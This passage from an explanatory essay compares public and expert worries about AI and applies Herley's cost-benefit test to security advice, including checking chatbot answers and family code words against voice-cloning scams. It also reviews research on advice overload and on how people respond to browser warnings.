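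The public's first two worries are also on the experts' list. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts still put the chance at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. Only three other risks stayed above 10%.

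Some of the remaining difference comes from the questions, because the public was thinking about its own life and surroundings while the experts were rating risks to the world. The rest could come from knowledge, in which case it should shrink once both sides have the same facts, or from values, in which case it should persist.

People seem to overlook weapons, cyberattacks and reckless competition between AI companies mostly because they don't know about them. Ordinary users don't come across these risks, and Li's participants rarely thought of malicious use, though people who read about the fake train accident quickly saw the harm. The same seems at least partly true of data collection. If people can name a harm as soon as they see an example, they probably overlooked it for some reason other than thinking it unimportant.

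The worry about losing the ability to think for oneself is harder to explain that way. Experts ranked overreliance on AI 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth among their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale left out. Learning how chatbots work won't change the mind of someone who thinks it terrible for people to stop thinking for themselves. The scale also contains value judgements. If a million deaths and $100 billion in losses count as equally bad, each death is worth $100,000, which a well-informed person could reject. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

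The argument over theft mixes a factual question, how much copyrighted writing a company used, with a partly moral one, whether it owed the writers anything. People who know all the facts still disagree about the second.

Interests may also play a part. Moreira, Bogucka and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public worried about losing control to AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures talked about regulation and saw many benefits. Moreira and colleagues suspect that the talk of regulation draws attention away from making money, but magazine interviews can't establish that. Better evidence comes from within the list, where academics and people who weren't billionaires were closer to the public than the others were. Academics presumably know at least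 as much about AI as billionaires do, so ignorance probably isn't the only reason the public disagrees with the powerful.

### Are lay pictures simply wrong?

Some lay beliefs are plainly false, such as the idea that AI is unbiased. But in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) finds some truth in each of six widespread beliefs. For example, people who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" are right that companies first train these models to predict the next word, but they overlook what happens afterward. Companies train the models further on people's preferences and connect them to search engines and other programs, so nobody can tell from the first stage alone what the finished product will be able to do.

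Users can also misunderstand a chatbot's memory, thinking that it remembers everything about them or nothing at all. Each belief is right about one part of the system. The trained model does not learn from a conversation as it goes along, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but the company may store earlier conversations separately and supply them to the model later. A user who thinks the chatbot remembers everything may trust it to have learned from him when it hasn't, while one who thinks it remembers nothing may be startled when it mentions last month's trip.

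Experts hold folk models too. Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, regardless of the education of the person giving it, and found the same confusions in academic publishers' rules for researchers. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns that some models give an incomplete picture because they only have information published before a certain date. Whether an answer has this gap depends on whether the product looks up current material.

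There is also no single expert list to judge the public's answers against. When 272 experts each picked their three main concerns from 24 risks, the most popular risk came up in 26.8% of answers, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. The specialists who checked the Waso situations sometimes disagreed about which failure a situation showed, and one was unsure when a use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as unanticipated.

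A crude lay picture can also lead to the right decision, as the thermostat owners showed. One person who read about the friend with a nut allergy said they did ask AI for recipes, but wouldn't in this case because AI makes mistakes and "It could be life and death". That person may not have known how a language model picks its words, but didn't need to know that to keep the friend safe.

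## When is it reasonable to ignore safety advice?

Unlike the person with the allergic friend, people who write safety advice seldom distinguish between answers that could be dangerous and answers that couldn't. They tell everyone to check everything, and tend to blame laziness or ignorance when people don't.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore most security advice are behaving rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. In 2007 he had given security experts a talk about the password habits of half a million web users, and they laughed whenever a slide showed bad ones. According to Gantenbein's *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), the laughter made him suspect that the experts, not the users, were out of touch.

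### Passwords, web addresses and certificate errors

Websites at the time typically told users to choose a long password with digits and symbols, never write it down, change it often and use a different one on every site. The average user had 25 accounts but only six or seven passwords, so obeying the last rule alone would have meant remembering almost four times as many. Herley thought following these rules brought little benefit. If a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, a six-digit PIN is strong enough. Changing passwords often helps only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen one. Even the strongest password is useless if its owner types it into a fake website or a hidden program on the computer records keystrokes.

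Cormac Herley estimated PayPal's yearly fraud losses at $8.8 million, or about 13 cents for each of its 70 million users, which is worth about a minute of work at the minimum wage. The estimate is shaky. He quotes a fraud rate of 0.41% but uses 0.49%, and he applies it to PayPal's revenue. If the rate referred to all the money that PayPal moved, the losses would be far larger. His argument about who bears the losses holds up better. American banks refunded nearly all such thefts, and federal rules limited a customer's share to $50 if she reported the theft within two days, so most of the savings from customers' caution went to the banks.

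Phishing uses fake messages and websites to trick people into handing over passwords. Early fake sites often had addresses made of numbers, so experts told people to distrust those addresses. Criminals moved on to near-misspellings such as "paypa1", with a digit at the end, and experts told people to look for typos. Then criminals put a company's real name at the front of a longer address that they controlled, and people had to learn to read addresses from right to left. Some genuine sites also broke the rules. Bank of Ireland's customers, for example, banked online at an address that didn't contain the bank's name. Careful readers could therefore sometimes spot a fake site, but they could never be sure that a site was genuine.

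Herley's last case was certificate errors. A certificate is a digital document that verifies a website's identity, and browsers warn users when it has expired or doesn't match the site. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, and the few that did used valid ones, so practically every warning was caused by a mistake by the owner of a legitimate site. If heeding a warning has almost no benefit, it isn't worth even a few clicks.

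One weakness of this argument is that criminals may have avoided faulty certificates because browsers warn people about them, as Herley noted. If everyone learned to click through the warnings, criminals would have less reason to avoid such certificates. Herley wanted to stop pretending that each warning was useful to the person reading it, not to abolish certificates.

### What a minute a day costs

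Herley's best-known calculation concerns advice to inspect web addresses. He worked it out roughly as follows:

1. About 180 million American adults were online.
2. He valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage, so one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion.
3. A minute a day comes to about six hours a year, so a minute a day from everyone cost $15.9 billion a year.
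4. Phishing caused direct losses of about $60 million a year.
5. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each spent ten hours clearing up, that was 2.2 minutes a year for the average user, or $96 million in all.

Phishing cost about $156 million a year. Spending a minute a day trying to prevent it would cost about a hundred times as much, even if that minute prevented every attack.

The result doesn't depend much on the value of people's time. Even at $1 an hour, the advice would cost 16 times as much as phishing. The minute a day is less certain, because Herley assumed it rather than measured it. But even ten seconds a week spent checking web addresses adds up to about nine minutes a year, and on his other figures the break-even point is less than four.

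The externalities in his title are costs that fall on users. His example is a spam campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost time worth over $28,000, which the spammer had no reason to care about. People who write security advice are in a similar position, since a bank that adds another rule to its leaflet doesn't lose the time its customers spend on it.

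Herley wrote for advisers, and added a note that his paper should not encourage users to ignore advice. He accepted that most advice has some benefit. He wanted advisers to find out how many people actually fall victim to a threat before asking everyone to spend time guarding against it, and to drop old advice that is no longer worth the time it takes.

### A rule for deciding

Herley's test is that advice does more harm than good unless the effort costs less than the harm it prevents. For a single person, that means following advice when

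**p × L × s > C**

- *p* is the chance that the harm happens to her in a given year if she ignores the advice. For a harm that can happen many times, it is the expected number of times.
- *L* is the loss when it happens. It includes money nobody refunds, the time spent clearing up, and any injury or distress.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the advice prevents, from 0 to 1. It is low if the precaution doesn't work, or if people can't manage it under pressure.
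- *C* is the yearly cost of the effort, including false alarms and annoyance.

The rule works only if the numbers are right. The bus driver went wrong by, in effect, setting *p* at zero.

Some precautions also protect strangers, so the rule needs another term:

**(p × L × s) + B > C**

Here *B* is the value of the harm to other people that the same effort prevents. Suppose that installing updates takes the bus driver ten minutes a year, worth $2.42 at Herley's rate, and saves him $1 in expected losses. If he considers only himself, he is right not to bother. If the updates also keep his computer out of a botnet and so save strangers $3, the total benefit is $4 and the work is worth doing. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why telling him more about his own risk may not help. If the software company installs updates automatically, his cost falls almost to zero, and the $1 he saves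 is reason enough to leave them on.

### A family code word and a habit of checking

The FBI (2024, 2025) has advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to prove who is calling. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. That is about 4 cents per American household. Victims who mentioned AI in their complaints reported losing $893 million in total, most of it to fake investments.

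Many victims never report, and some don't know that AI was involved. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost of online crime is over seven times what people report to the FBI. If the same ratio holds for distress scams, the expected loss per household is about 27 cents a year, roughly equivalent to a 1 in 40,000 chance each year of losing $10,000.

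The table applies the rule to this tip and to the advice to check what chatbots say. Every number is illustrative except the chance for an average family, which follows from the estimates above. Time costs $14.50 an hour, as in Herley's calculation.

| Tip | Chance of harm | Average loss | Share prevented | Benefit | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word, average family | 1 in 40,000 a year | $10,000 | 60% | 15 cents a year | 48 cents a year |
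| Code word, exposed family | 1 in 4,000 a year | $10,000 | 60% | $1.50 a year | 48 cents a year |
| Checking an everyday chatbot answer | 1 in 20 answers | $3 | 80% | 12 cents an answer | 48 cents an answer |
| Checking a chatbot's medical answer | 1 in 20 answers | $400 | 90% | $18 an answer | $2.42 an answer |

The cost of the code word is based on the family spending ten minutes on it in total and the word lasting five years. On those assumptions, the cost exceeds the benefit for the average family by only 33 cents a year. If three people agree on a word in one minute over dinner, the cost falls to about 15 cents a year and the family breaks even. The benefit easily exceeds the cost for a more exposed family, such as one with a grandmother who has savings and a grandson who posts videos of himself talking. The grandmother also has less protection than the bank customers of 2009, because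 the federal rules they relied on cover transfers that someone else makes without permission, and she would be sending the money herself.

The 60 percent figure allows for families who forget their safe word. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor described choosing one from a funny story about her father's childhood and hoping everyone would remember it.

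Checking every chatbot answer is not worthwhile because the time adds up with each question. A woman who asks five everyday questions a day and spends two minutes checking each answer would spend 61 hours a year on checking. That time is worth $882, but she would avoid only about $219 worth of spoiled dinners and wasted trips, so she would be better off accepting the mistakes.

Checking a chatbot's answer is more worthwhile when the question is about a drug dose, even if the chatbot is wrong just as often. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to harm worth $20,000, such as a hospital stay, as assumed in the table, the average harm is $400 per wrong answer. Ten minutes spent reading the label or asking a pharmacist is then worth more than seven times what it costs. Checking becomes less worthwhile as chatbots improve, but with these figures it would still be worth doing until they answered fewer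 than about one medical question in 150 wrongly.

Many people already decide whether to check AI output based on the stakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Some of those who didn't check said they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. Another who didn't check said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more.

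The reasons people gave also show how they get this calculation wrong. One of Kelley's respondents trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", which again treats AI as a search engine and makes *p* look smaller than it is. Another 11% checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That works for a recipe that calls for a cup of salt, but a wrong drug dose can look normal to someone who isn't a pharmacist. The subject of the question is therefore a better guide to when to check than how odd the answer looks.

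Other people's interests can also change the result. A man who posts a chatbot's advice about a water leak to 200 neighbors may have little to lose himself if it's wrong, but the risk to his neighbors makes *B* large, so he should check it.

### Ruinous losses

A low average can hide very large losses for some people. The US Federal Trade Commission received about a million complaints about impostors in 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that about four in five involved no loss and the median loss among the rest was $700, but some people lost more than $1 million. Among people aged 60 or over who complained to the FBI, 12,444 had lost more than $100,000.

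Losing $100,000 in retirement is more than a hundred times as bad as losing $1,000, so *L* should reflect how much a loss hurts, not just its dollar amount. Economists often assume that losing a given fraction of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, a woman with $200,000 who loses all but $10,000 suffers about 300 times as much as if she had lost $2,000, though the loss is only 95 times as large. Her loss should therefore count for about three times its dollar value. This is why people sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

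A factor of three would bring the code word to about break-even for the average family, but the advice that takes a minute a day needed a factor of a hundred. Losses also vary by age, which is a reason to give different people different advice. Those reported to the FBI in 2025 come to roughly $97 for each American aged 60 or over and about $13 for each American in their twenties, so a precaution can be worth an older person's time but not a younger person's.

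### A threat that changes quickly

Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Past losses may also understate the current risk. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was never well protected, but was safe because skilled attackers spent their limited time on more valuable targets. Automation removes that limit, and it could expose people in the same way. A criminal who had to make each call himself might not have bothered with a pensioner, but a program can call far more people.

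The rule can handle this if *p* is a forecast for the coming years instead of last year's rate. How much the forecast matters depends on how close the advice already is to passing. If losses to distress scams grew by 25% a year, about as fast as fraud reported to the FTC grew in 2025, it would take a little over five years for the average family's expected savings from a code word to exceed the value of the ten minutes spent on it.

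Updating Herley's calculation changes the result less than one might expect. With about 250 million American adults now online, a minute a day at his hourly rate would cost $22 billion a year, more than all the losses reported to the FBI. Reported losses from phishing and similar tricks were $216 million, or $1.5 billion if multiplied by seven to allow for unreported cases. The minute would therefore still cost about 15 times as much as the losses. The real gap is probably smaller, because when a thief empties an account with a stolen password, the loss may be recorded under another category. A daily minute that helped against every kind of online crime would be much easier to justify, since it would only have to prevent 15% of losses if the advocacy group's total of $148 billion is right.

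### Do people actually calculate?

Herley wrote that users implicitly weigh costs and benefits, and that they understand the risks better than experts do. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this with real money. They gave online workers a simulated bank account that held up to $5 and required a daily login. The researchers told each person that the chance of a "hacker" emptying the account was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to their phone as well as a password, and the researchers told them that this would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks.

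In the first round, 48% of the 125 participants made the choice that paid best after counting the cost of participants' time, about the same as if they had tossed a coin. When 107 of them played again with new odds, the figure rose to 58%, so some had probably learned from experience. Where the risk was highest, 63% chose well in the first round and 75% in the second. But people's first-round choices were the strongest predictor of their second-round choices. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people the odds, so they are unlikely to choose better.

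That is a problem for Herley's claim that ordinary people have judged the risks correctly. He inferred this from their behavior, writing that "users have decided that the cost is far too great". But if ignoring advice proves that it isn't worth following, then ignoring it could never be a mistake. A bank can still use the rule to decide what to put in a leaflet, whether or not its customers do the calculation themselves.

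Redmiles and her coauthors also estimated what better advice might be worth, using made-up risks for workers on the website where they had recruited participants. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had a 20% chance a year of losing a week's earnings to a hacker, that the rest had a 1% chance, and that two-factor authentication would prevent half the losses. Requiring it of 1,000 workers would cost $275 a week in time and save $148. Recommending it only to workers who would save more than it cost them would cost $32 and save $128.

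### Advice that nobody can prove wrong

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical reason why advisers don't notice that so much advice fails the test and withdraw it. We can see that an account was insecure when someone breaks into it, but we can never see that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet.

A claim that some precaution is necessary cannot be refuted, because no one can prove that a person who skips it is safe. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but someone who believes that nobody is safe with a short password could answer that his account might be broken into tomorrow. A claim that a precaution is sufficient is easy to test. If an adviser says that a long password makes an account safe, one break-in to an account with a long password proves him wrong.

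The list of precautions can grow as new attacks appear, but no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary. People also have no way to tell which precautions matter most, since each rests on its own untested assumptions. The list can become impossible to follow. Using a different strong password for each of 100 accounts, for example, would require memorizing as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

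The claim that a precaution "improves" security can't be proved wrong unless the adviser also says what difference we should see. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Herley recommends stating the conditions and the expected result so that the claim can be tested. For example, a study could test whether people who read the label before acting on a chatbot's advice about medicine take fewer wrong doses, but no result could disprove the instruction "You must check everything AI tells you."

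Testing such claims may still be impractical. If 1 family in 40,000 loses money to a distress scam each year and a code word halves that, researchers would need nearly two million families in each of two groups to have a good chance of seeing the difference within a year. They could more easily stage fake calls and count how many families ask for the word, which would measure *s* but not *p*.

### Where the sum breaks down

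None of this works well for a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fraud statistics may be incomplete, but there are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate *p*, and no one would survive one to make the estimate. An undated prediction that AI will destroy humanity is also the kind of claim that Herley showed to be unfalsifiable, because another year without a catastrophe doesn't disprove it. That doesn't make the prediction false, but people have to judge it by the arguments for it instead of by experience.

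One person's effort also changes very little. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and that each life is worth $10 million, close to the values that US agencies use. Each person's expected loss is then $10,000 a year, far more than the cents and dollars above. Now suppose that a woman spends an hour, worth $14.50, writing to her representative, and that her letter reduces the risk by one part in a trillion. Her own expected benefit is a millionth of a cent, far less than the value of her hour.

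If she counts the benefit to the other eight billion people alive, it comes to $80 and the letter passes the cost-benefit test. But if the letter reduces the risk by one part in 100 trillion, the benefit is 80 cents and it fails again. Nobody can tell these two cases apart, and the estimate of *p* is just as uncertain. Her effect may also depend on what others do. If a law needs a million supporters, one letter on its own adds almost nothing, though the last few may make a large difference. She could reasonably write the letter or not, because the calculation doesn't settle the choice.

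## What happens when there is too much advice?

A family can choose a code word in a minute, but it also hears that it should use a different password for every account, install updates promptly, cover the laptop's camera, check what chatbots say and distrust links. Each tip may be worth the effort, but the family won't follow all of them. Its safety depends on which ones it picks, and advisers give it little help with that. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), three researchers at Google, remarked that a quick search turns up more security tips than anyone could follow in a lifetime.

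### Counting the tips

Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected the advice people would find if they looked for it. They paid 50 online workers to write search queries, half of them after reading a news story about security, and in September 2017 they saved Google's top 20 results for each of the 110 usable queries. They also asked ten people, including security researchers and librarians, which websites they would recommend. Removing pages that weren't mainly about online safety left 1,264 documents. Only 614 of those contained advice for ordinary users, and the rest were advertisements or didn't recommend any action.

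Two of the researchers found 2,780 pieces of advice in the documents, which included 374 distinct tips. The US government alone offered 205 of those tips.

The team then had 1,586 members of the public and 41 security professionals judge the advice. To measure clarity, the team asked people to fill in words missing from the documents. Readers thought the average document was somewhat easy, but their scores showed low to partial understanding, and scores on documents about passwords averaged only 44%. The team also asked three members of the public about each tip, and they were at least somewhat confident that they could follow about three quarters of the tips. Forty-nine tips got very poor ratings for confidence, time, disruption or difficulty. These included "use unique passwords" and "use a password manager", each of which the professionals thought would halve a user's risk.

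Three professionals also judged whether each tip would make a typical user safer. A majority said yes for 333 tips, or 89%. They called 26 useless and seven harmful, and could not agree on the other eight. These ratings are opinions, and some were out of date. For example, all three thought it harmful to keep a password until someone steals it, although the US standards institute had already dropped its advice to change passwords regularly.

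### A top five with 143 tips in it

The professionals also said how highly they would recommend each tip. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019) gives the full results, along with the public's ratings of the same tips.

| Typical rating | Tips, by professionals | Tips, by the public |
|---|---|---|
| The most important thing to do | 3 | 51 |
| In the top three | 22 | 96 |
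| In the top five | 118 | 103 |
| In the top ten | 187 | 80 |
| Worth doing, but not in the top ten | 39 | 42 |
| Not worth recommending | 5 | 2 |

The professionals put 143 tips in the top five or higher, and 330 of the 374 in the top ten.

Disagreement among professionals about which five tips are best can't explain numbers this large. Each of the 374 tips got three ratings, about 1,100 in all. If raters had been strict, only about 15 of those ratings would have placed a tip in the top five. The professionals were generous because they saw tips in random batches of ten, never the whole list, so the study's design made their failure to rank look worse than it might have been. But someone who adds a tip to a bank's leaflet is in much the same position, considering one sensible idea at a time.

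Redmiles also used software to work out a full ranking from the partial ratings. Three of the professionals' top ten tips were versions of the advice to use a different password for each account. Another was "remember your passwords", but nobody with 100 accounts could follow both pieces of advice.

The estimates of how much each tip helps have a similar problem. The median estimate was that a tip reduces risk by 37.5%. If each tip removed that share of the remaining risk, five tips would remove 90% of it and ten would remove 99%, so the other 300 would add almost nothing. Either the estimates are too high or the tips protect against different dangers. Redmiles said in The Daily Swig's *Proof that bombarding users with too much* that none of the advice made clear what threat it was meant to stop, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

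### Which tips people choose

For two tips picked at random, the public and the professionals agreed on which was more important about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of people who said they followed a tip correlated more strongly with the public's ranking (0.60) than with the professionals' (0.21). People were also more likely to follow tips that seemed quick and easy, though these correlations (0.31 to 0.39) were weaker than the one with the public's ranking. Some people may call a tip important because they already follow it.

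Old advice benefits from being familiar. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Users (Computed with Matrix Factorization)*, which comes from the same data, ranks "Change passwords often" right next to "Update applications".

In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion and colleagues had already found that ordinary users try to protect themselves, but not in the ways experts would choose. They asked 231 people with at least five years in computer security, and 294 online workers, to name the three most important things they did to stay safe.

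- Installing updates: 35% of the experts and 2% of the others.
- Running antivirus software: 7% of the experts and 42% of the others.
- Changing passwords often: 2% of the experts and 21% of the others.

The paper's title comes from a participant who preferred memorizing passwords to using a password manager "because no one can hack my mind". This is a folk model of the kind Wash described. The participant was right that software can be hacked, but the model leaves out thieves who steal a password from one website and try it on others.

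The experts also disagreed about what advice to give. Asked for the three tips they would give someone who isn't good with technology, the same 231 people gave 152 different ones, 107 of which were each suggested by three experts or fewer. Some told people never to click on links in email, and others only to avoid links from strangers. According to the IEEE Computer Society, which published the list, the Google researchers hoped their colleagues would shorten it.

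Two teams have since repeated the survey. Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, found little change. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, found more change when they surveyed 990 Americans and 75 mostly European experts. Only 17% of the non-experts now named antivirus software, and 93% used two-factor authentication on at least one account. Some of the change may come from the sample, since the earlier surveys used a different website and mostly reached younger people. However, 44% of non-experts still did not use a password manager, compared with 9% of experts.

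Ortloff and colleagues suggest that two-factor authentication spread because it became easier to use and some services required it. Antivirus protection now comes with Windows, so people no longer have to think about it. Neither change shows that people had learned to tell good advice from bad.

Experts also often don't follow their own advice. In the same survey, 80% thought it good advice not to open attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% followed it. They may know when an exception is safe, which the rule alone doesn't explain to the people they advise.

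### Why the lists keep growing

*Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people who write security advice for the general public. The writers collected material from many sources, drafted a text, sent it to senior staff and sometimes lawyers, and published it. They tried to cover as much as possible and made few deliberate attempts to cut anything or to say what mattered most. They usually went back to a text only after a major security incident, and then added to it.

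A writer has good reasons to add new tips and keep old ones. Someone may blame her if she leaves out a tip that would have kept a customer from losing money, but nobody will complain if she adds one that wastes two minutes of every customer's time. And, as Herley argued, she can't show that an old tip is useless.

Advice also adds up even when each tip takes little time. If each of the 333 tips the professionals approved took ten minutes a year, together they would take about 55 hours. Researchers who study security at work call the effort people are willing to make a compliance budget. Once it has run out, people can only leave a new tip unread or drop an old one to follow it, and the old one may have been better.

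Longer lists are also more likely to contain a mistake. Documents in which the professionals approved every tip had 4.7 tips on average, while those with at least one useless, harmful or disputed tip had 11.2. Much of this difference is expected, since every extra tip is another chance to be wrong.

### Official advice about AI

Advice about AI is newer, but officials are already adding it to the advice people get. In December 2024 the FBI published seven tips as part of a warning about criminals who use generative AI.

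| FBI tip | How it compares with other advice |
|---|---|
| Agree on a secret word with your family | New to most families |
| Look for flaws in pictures and videos | Gets less useful as the software improves |
| Listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words | Conflicts with the Federal Trade Commission's advice |
| Limit the pictures and recordings of yourself online | Old privacy advice |
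| Hang up and call the organization on a number you have looked up | Old fraud advice |
| Give no sensitive information to people you know only online or by phone | Old fraud advice |
| Send such people no money, gift cards or cryptocurrency | Old fraud advice |

The old advice about fraud still works, no matter how convincing the fake is. A grandmother who never sends gift cards to a caller is safe from both human impostors and cloned voices.

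The tip about listening to the voice conflicts with earlier advice. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission told people who get such a call, "Don't trust the voice", and advised them to call the relative on a known number. Someone who has read both warnings must choose between them while a frightened voice is asking for money. Listening is easier because she is already doing it. She may then reason, like the man who expected every computer voice to sound flat, that a caller who sounds right must be real. The FBI repeated the tip in May 2025, in a notice about criminals impersonating officials, and added that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

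Other tips are out of date, but no one has withdrawn them. People have long heard that bad grammar is a sign of a fraudulent email, and users in the Maryland data still ranked that tip close to updating software. But the FBI warned in 2024 that generative AI can correct the mistakes that used to give criminals away.

Officials also send mixed messages about whether to use AI. In January 2025 the British government published a plan to spread AI quickly through the economy and public services. In 2023 the country's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended that people keep sensitive information out of public chatbots. The two messages are compatible, but they are too general to guide a council clerk whose manager wants her to draft letters with a chatbot. Nearly every letter contains someone's name, address and personal problems, so she needs to know which program her employer has approved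 and what she may type into it.

The security experts whom Ortloff's team interviewed also strongly advised people not to give personal information to AI. In the survey, though, one expert wasn't sure what counts as "unnecessary" personal information. Only 65% of experts said they avoided sharing it, compared with 89% of non-experts. People can easily believe they follow such a vague tip.

### Could more information help?

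The best argument for a long list of advice is that people face different dangers. A woman hiding from a former partner needs to know about location tracking, while a pensioner with savings needs to know about fake investments. Some experts in Ortloff's study wanted more advice for particular groups and devices, and the Google researchers acknowledged that security may be too complicated for a handful of rules. A catalog of 374 tips could serve everyone if each person could find the few that apply to them. Advisers would have to say whom each tip is for and what it prevents, which none of the advisers in the Redmiles study clearly did. Chatbots might one day do this sorting, but neither group in Ortloff's survey was enthusiastic about asking them for security advice.

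Some evidence also suggests that people cope with long lists better than the word "overload" implies. For nearly 70% of the tips in Redmiles's data, most of the people asked said they followed the tip. But only three people answered for each tip, and they were asked whether they followed it at least some of the time, so someone who had once chosen a new password for one account could truthfully say yes. Wash and his colleagues had also found such self-reports mostly unreliable.

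A short list also has dangers, because it concentrates people's effort on whatever its writers believe. If the professionals in the Redmiles study had written a list of five tips, they might have included regular password changes, and millions of people would have used up their limited patience on a habit the standards institute had abandoned. Redmiles and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how often people who follow each practice get hacked, and then recommend only the few practices that help most. They also want one public authority to keep the list, much as the surgeon general does for health advice.

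The evidence for short, ranked lists is still indirect. People tend to do what they consider most important, so a clear ranking might change what they do, but nobody in this line of research seems to have tested this by randomly assigning people different lists. A bank could do so fairly easily. It could send all seven FBI tips to a random half of a group of willing customers and only the advice to hang up and call back to the other half, then make fake calls a few months later and count how many in each half hung up.

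## Which warnings about everyday AI hazards lead to useful protection?

Browsers can record whether people turn back after seeing a warning, whereas a bank seldom learns what its customers did with a leaflet. The browser records date from before chatbots, but they are some of the best evidence on how people respond to on-screen warnings.

### What browsers recorded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted responses to 25.4 million warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome in May and June 2013. Each warning replaced the page a person was trying to open and let them turn back or continue. Some warnings were about sites that install harmful programs (malware), others about phishing sites, and the rest about the certificate errors that Herley had written about. The table shows how often people continued despite the warning.

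| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In most earlier laboratory studies, more than half of the participants clicked past certificate warnings. Many of those warnings were badly designed, and in one study over 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them. Akhawe and Felt had no comparison group without warnings. But people who saw a warning were already on their way to the site, so most would presumably have gone there without the warning.

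Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, because the browsers checked addresses against a list of dangerous sites that Google kept up to date. Certificate warnings were often wrong, and earlier researchers had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false one. People therefore had good reason to take malware warnings more seriously.

Chrome users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Part of it comes from how the warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a person's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and ignore half of them. In Chrome, the same behavior would produce ten warnings, 90% of them ignored. Chrome also didn't let users bypass certificate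 errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the count left those warnings out. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this omission could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

People made these decisions quickly. Of those who continued past a Chrome certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. Extra steps didn't deter most people, as 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning also made the third.

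A warning therefore has to work almost at a glance. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania used graphics to make the safe choice stand out. Many more people then chose it, though few understood the text. The prominent button made up for that lack of understanding, but it helps only while it is on the screen, and pressing it doesn't teach people what to do about a suspicious phone call.

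Warnings that don't interrupt people protect them much less than warnings that do. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory experiment in which Serge Egelman and colleagues sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. Nobody who saw Firefox's warning, which stopped them until they responded, fell for the fake site. With Internet Explorer, people fell for it 45% of the time when the warning interrupted them and 90% of the time when it didn't.

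### How warnings wear off

People pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome accounted for 56% of certificate warnings. People ignored it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and they decided faster. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to study habituation. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the researchers varied the warning's appearance.

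People can pay less attention to a warning without making worse decisions, since they may recognise it at once and still obey it. A three-week experiment tested this on the phones of 102 students. The students learned to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card, and then picked apps from a store that the researchers had secretly set up. They saw about five permission notices each weekday.

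On the first day, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose notices always had the same design refused 55%, and those whose notices kept changing refused 76%. None of the apps did any harm, so some students may have stopped believing the notices rather than stopped noticing them. But that was true for both groups, so it can't easily explain why the students with changing notices refused more.

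### Training people in advance

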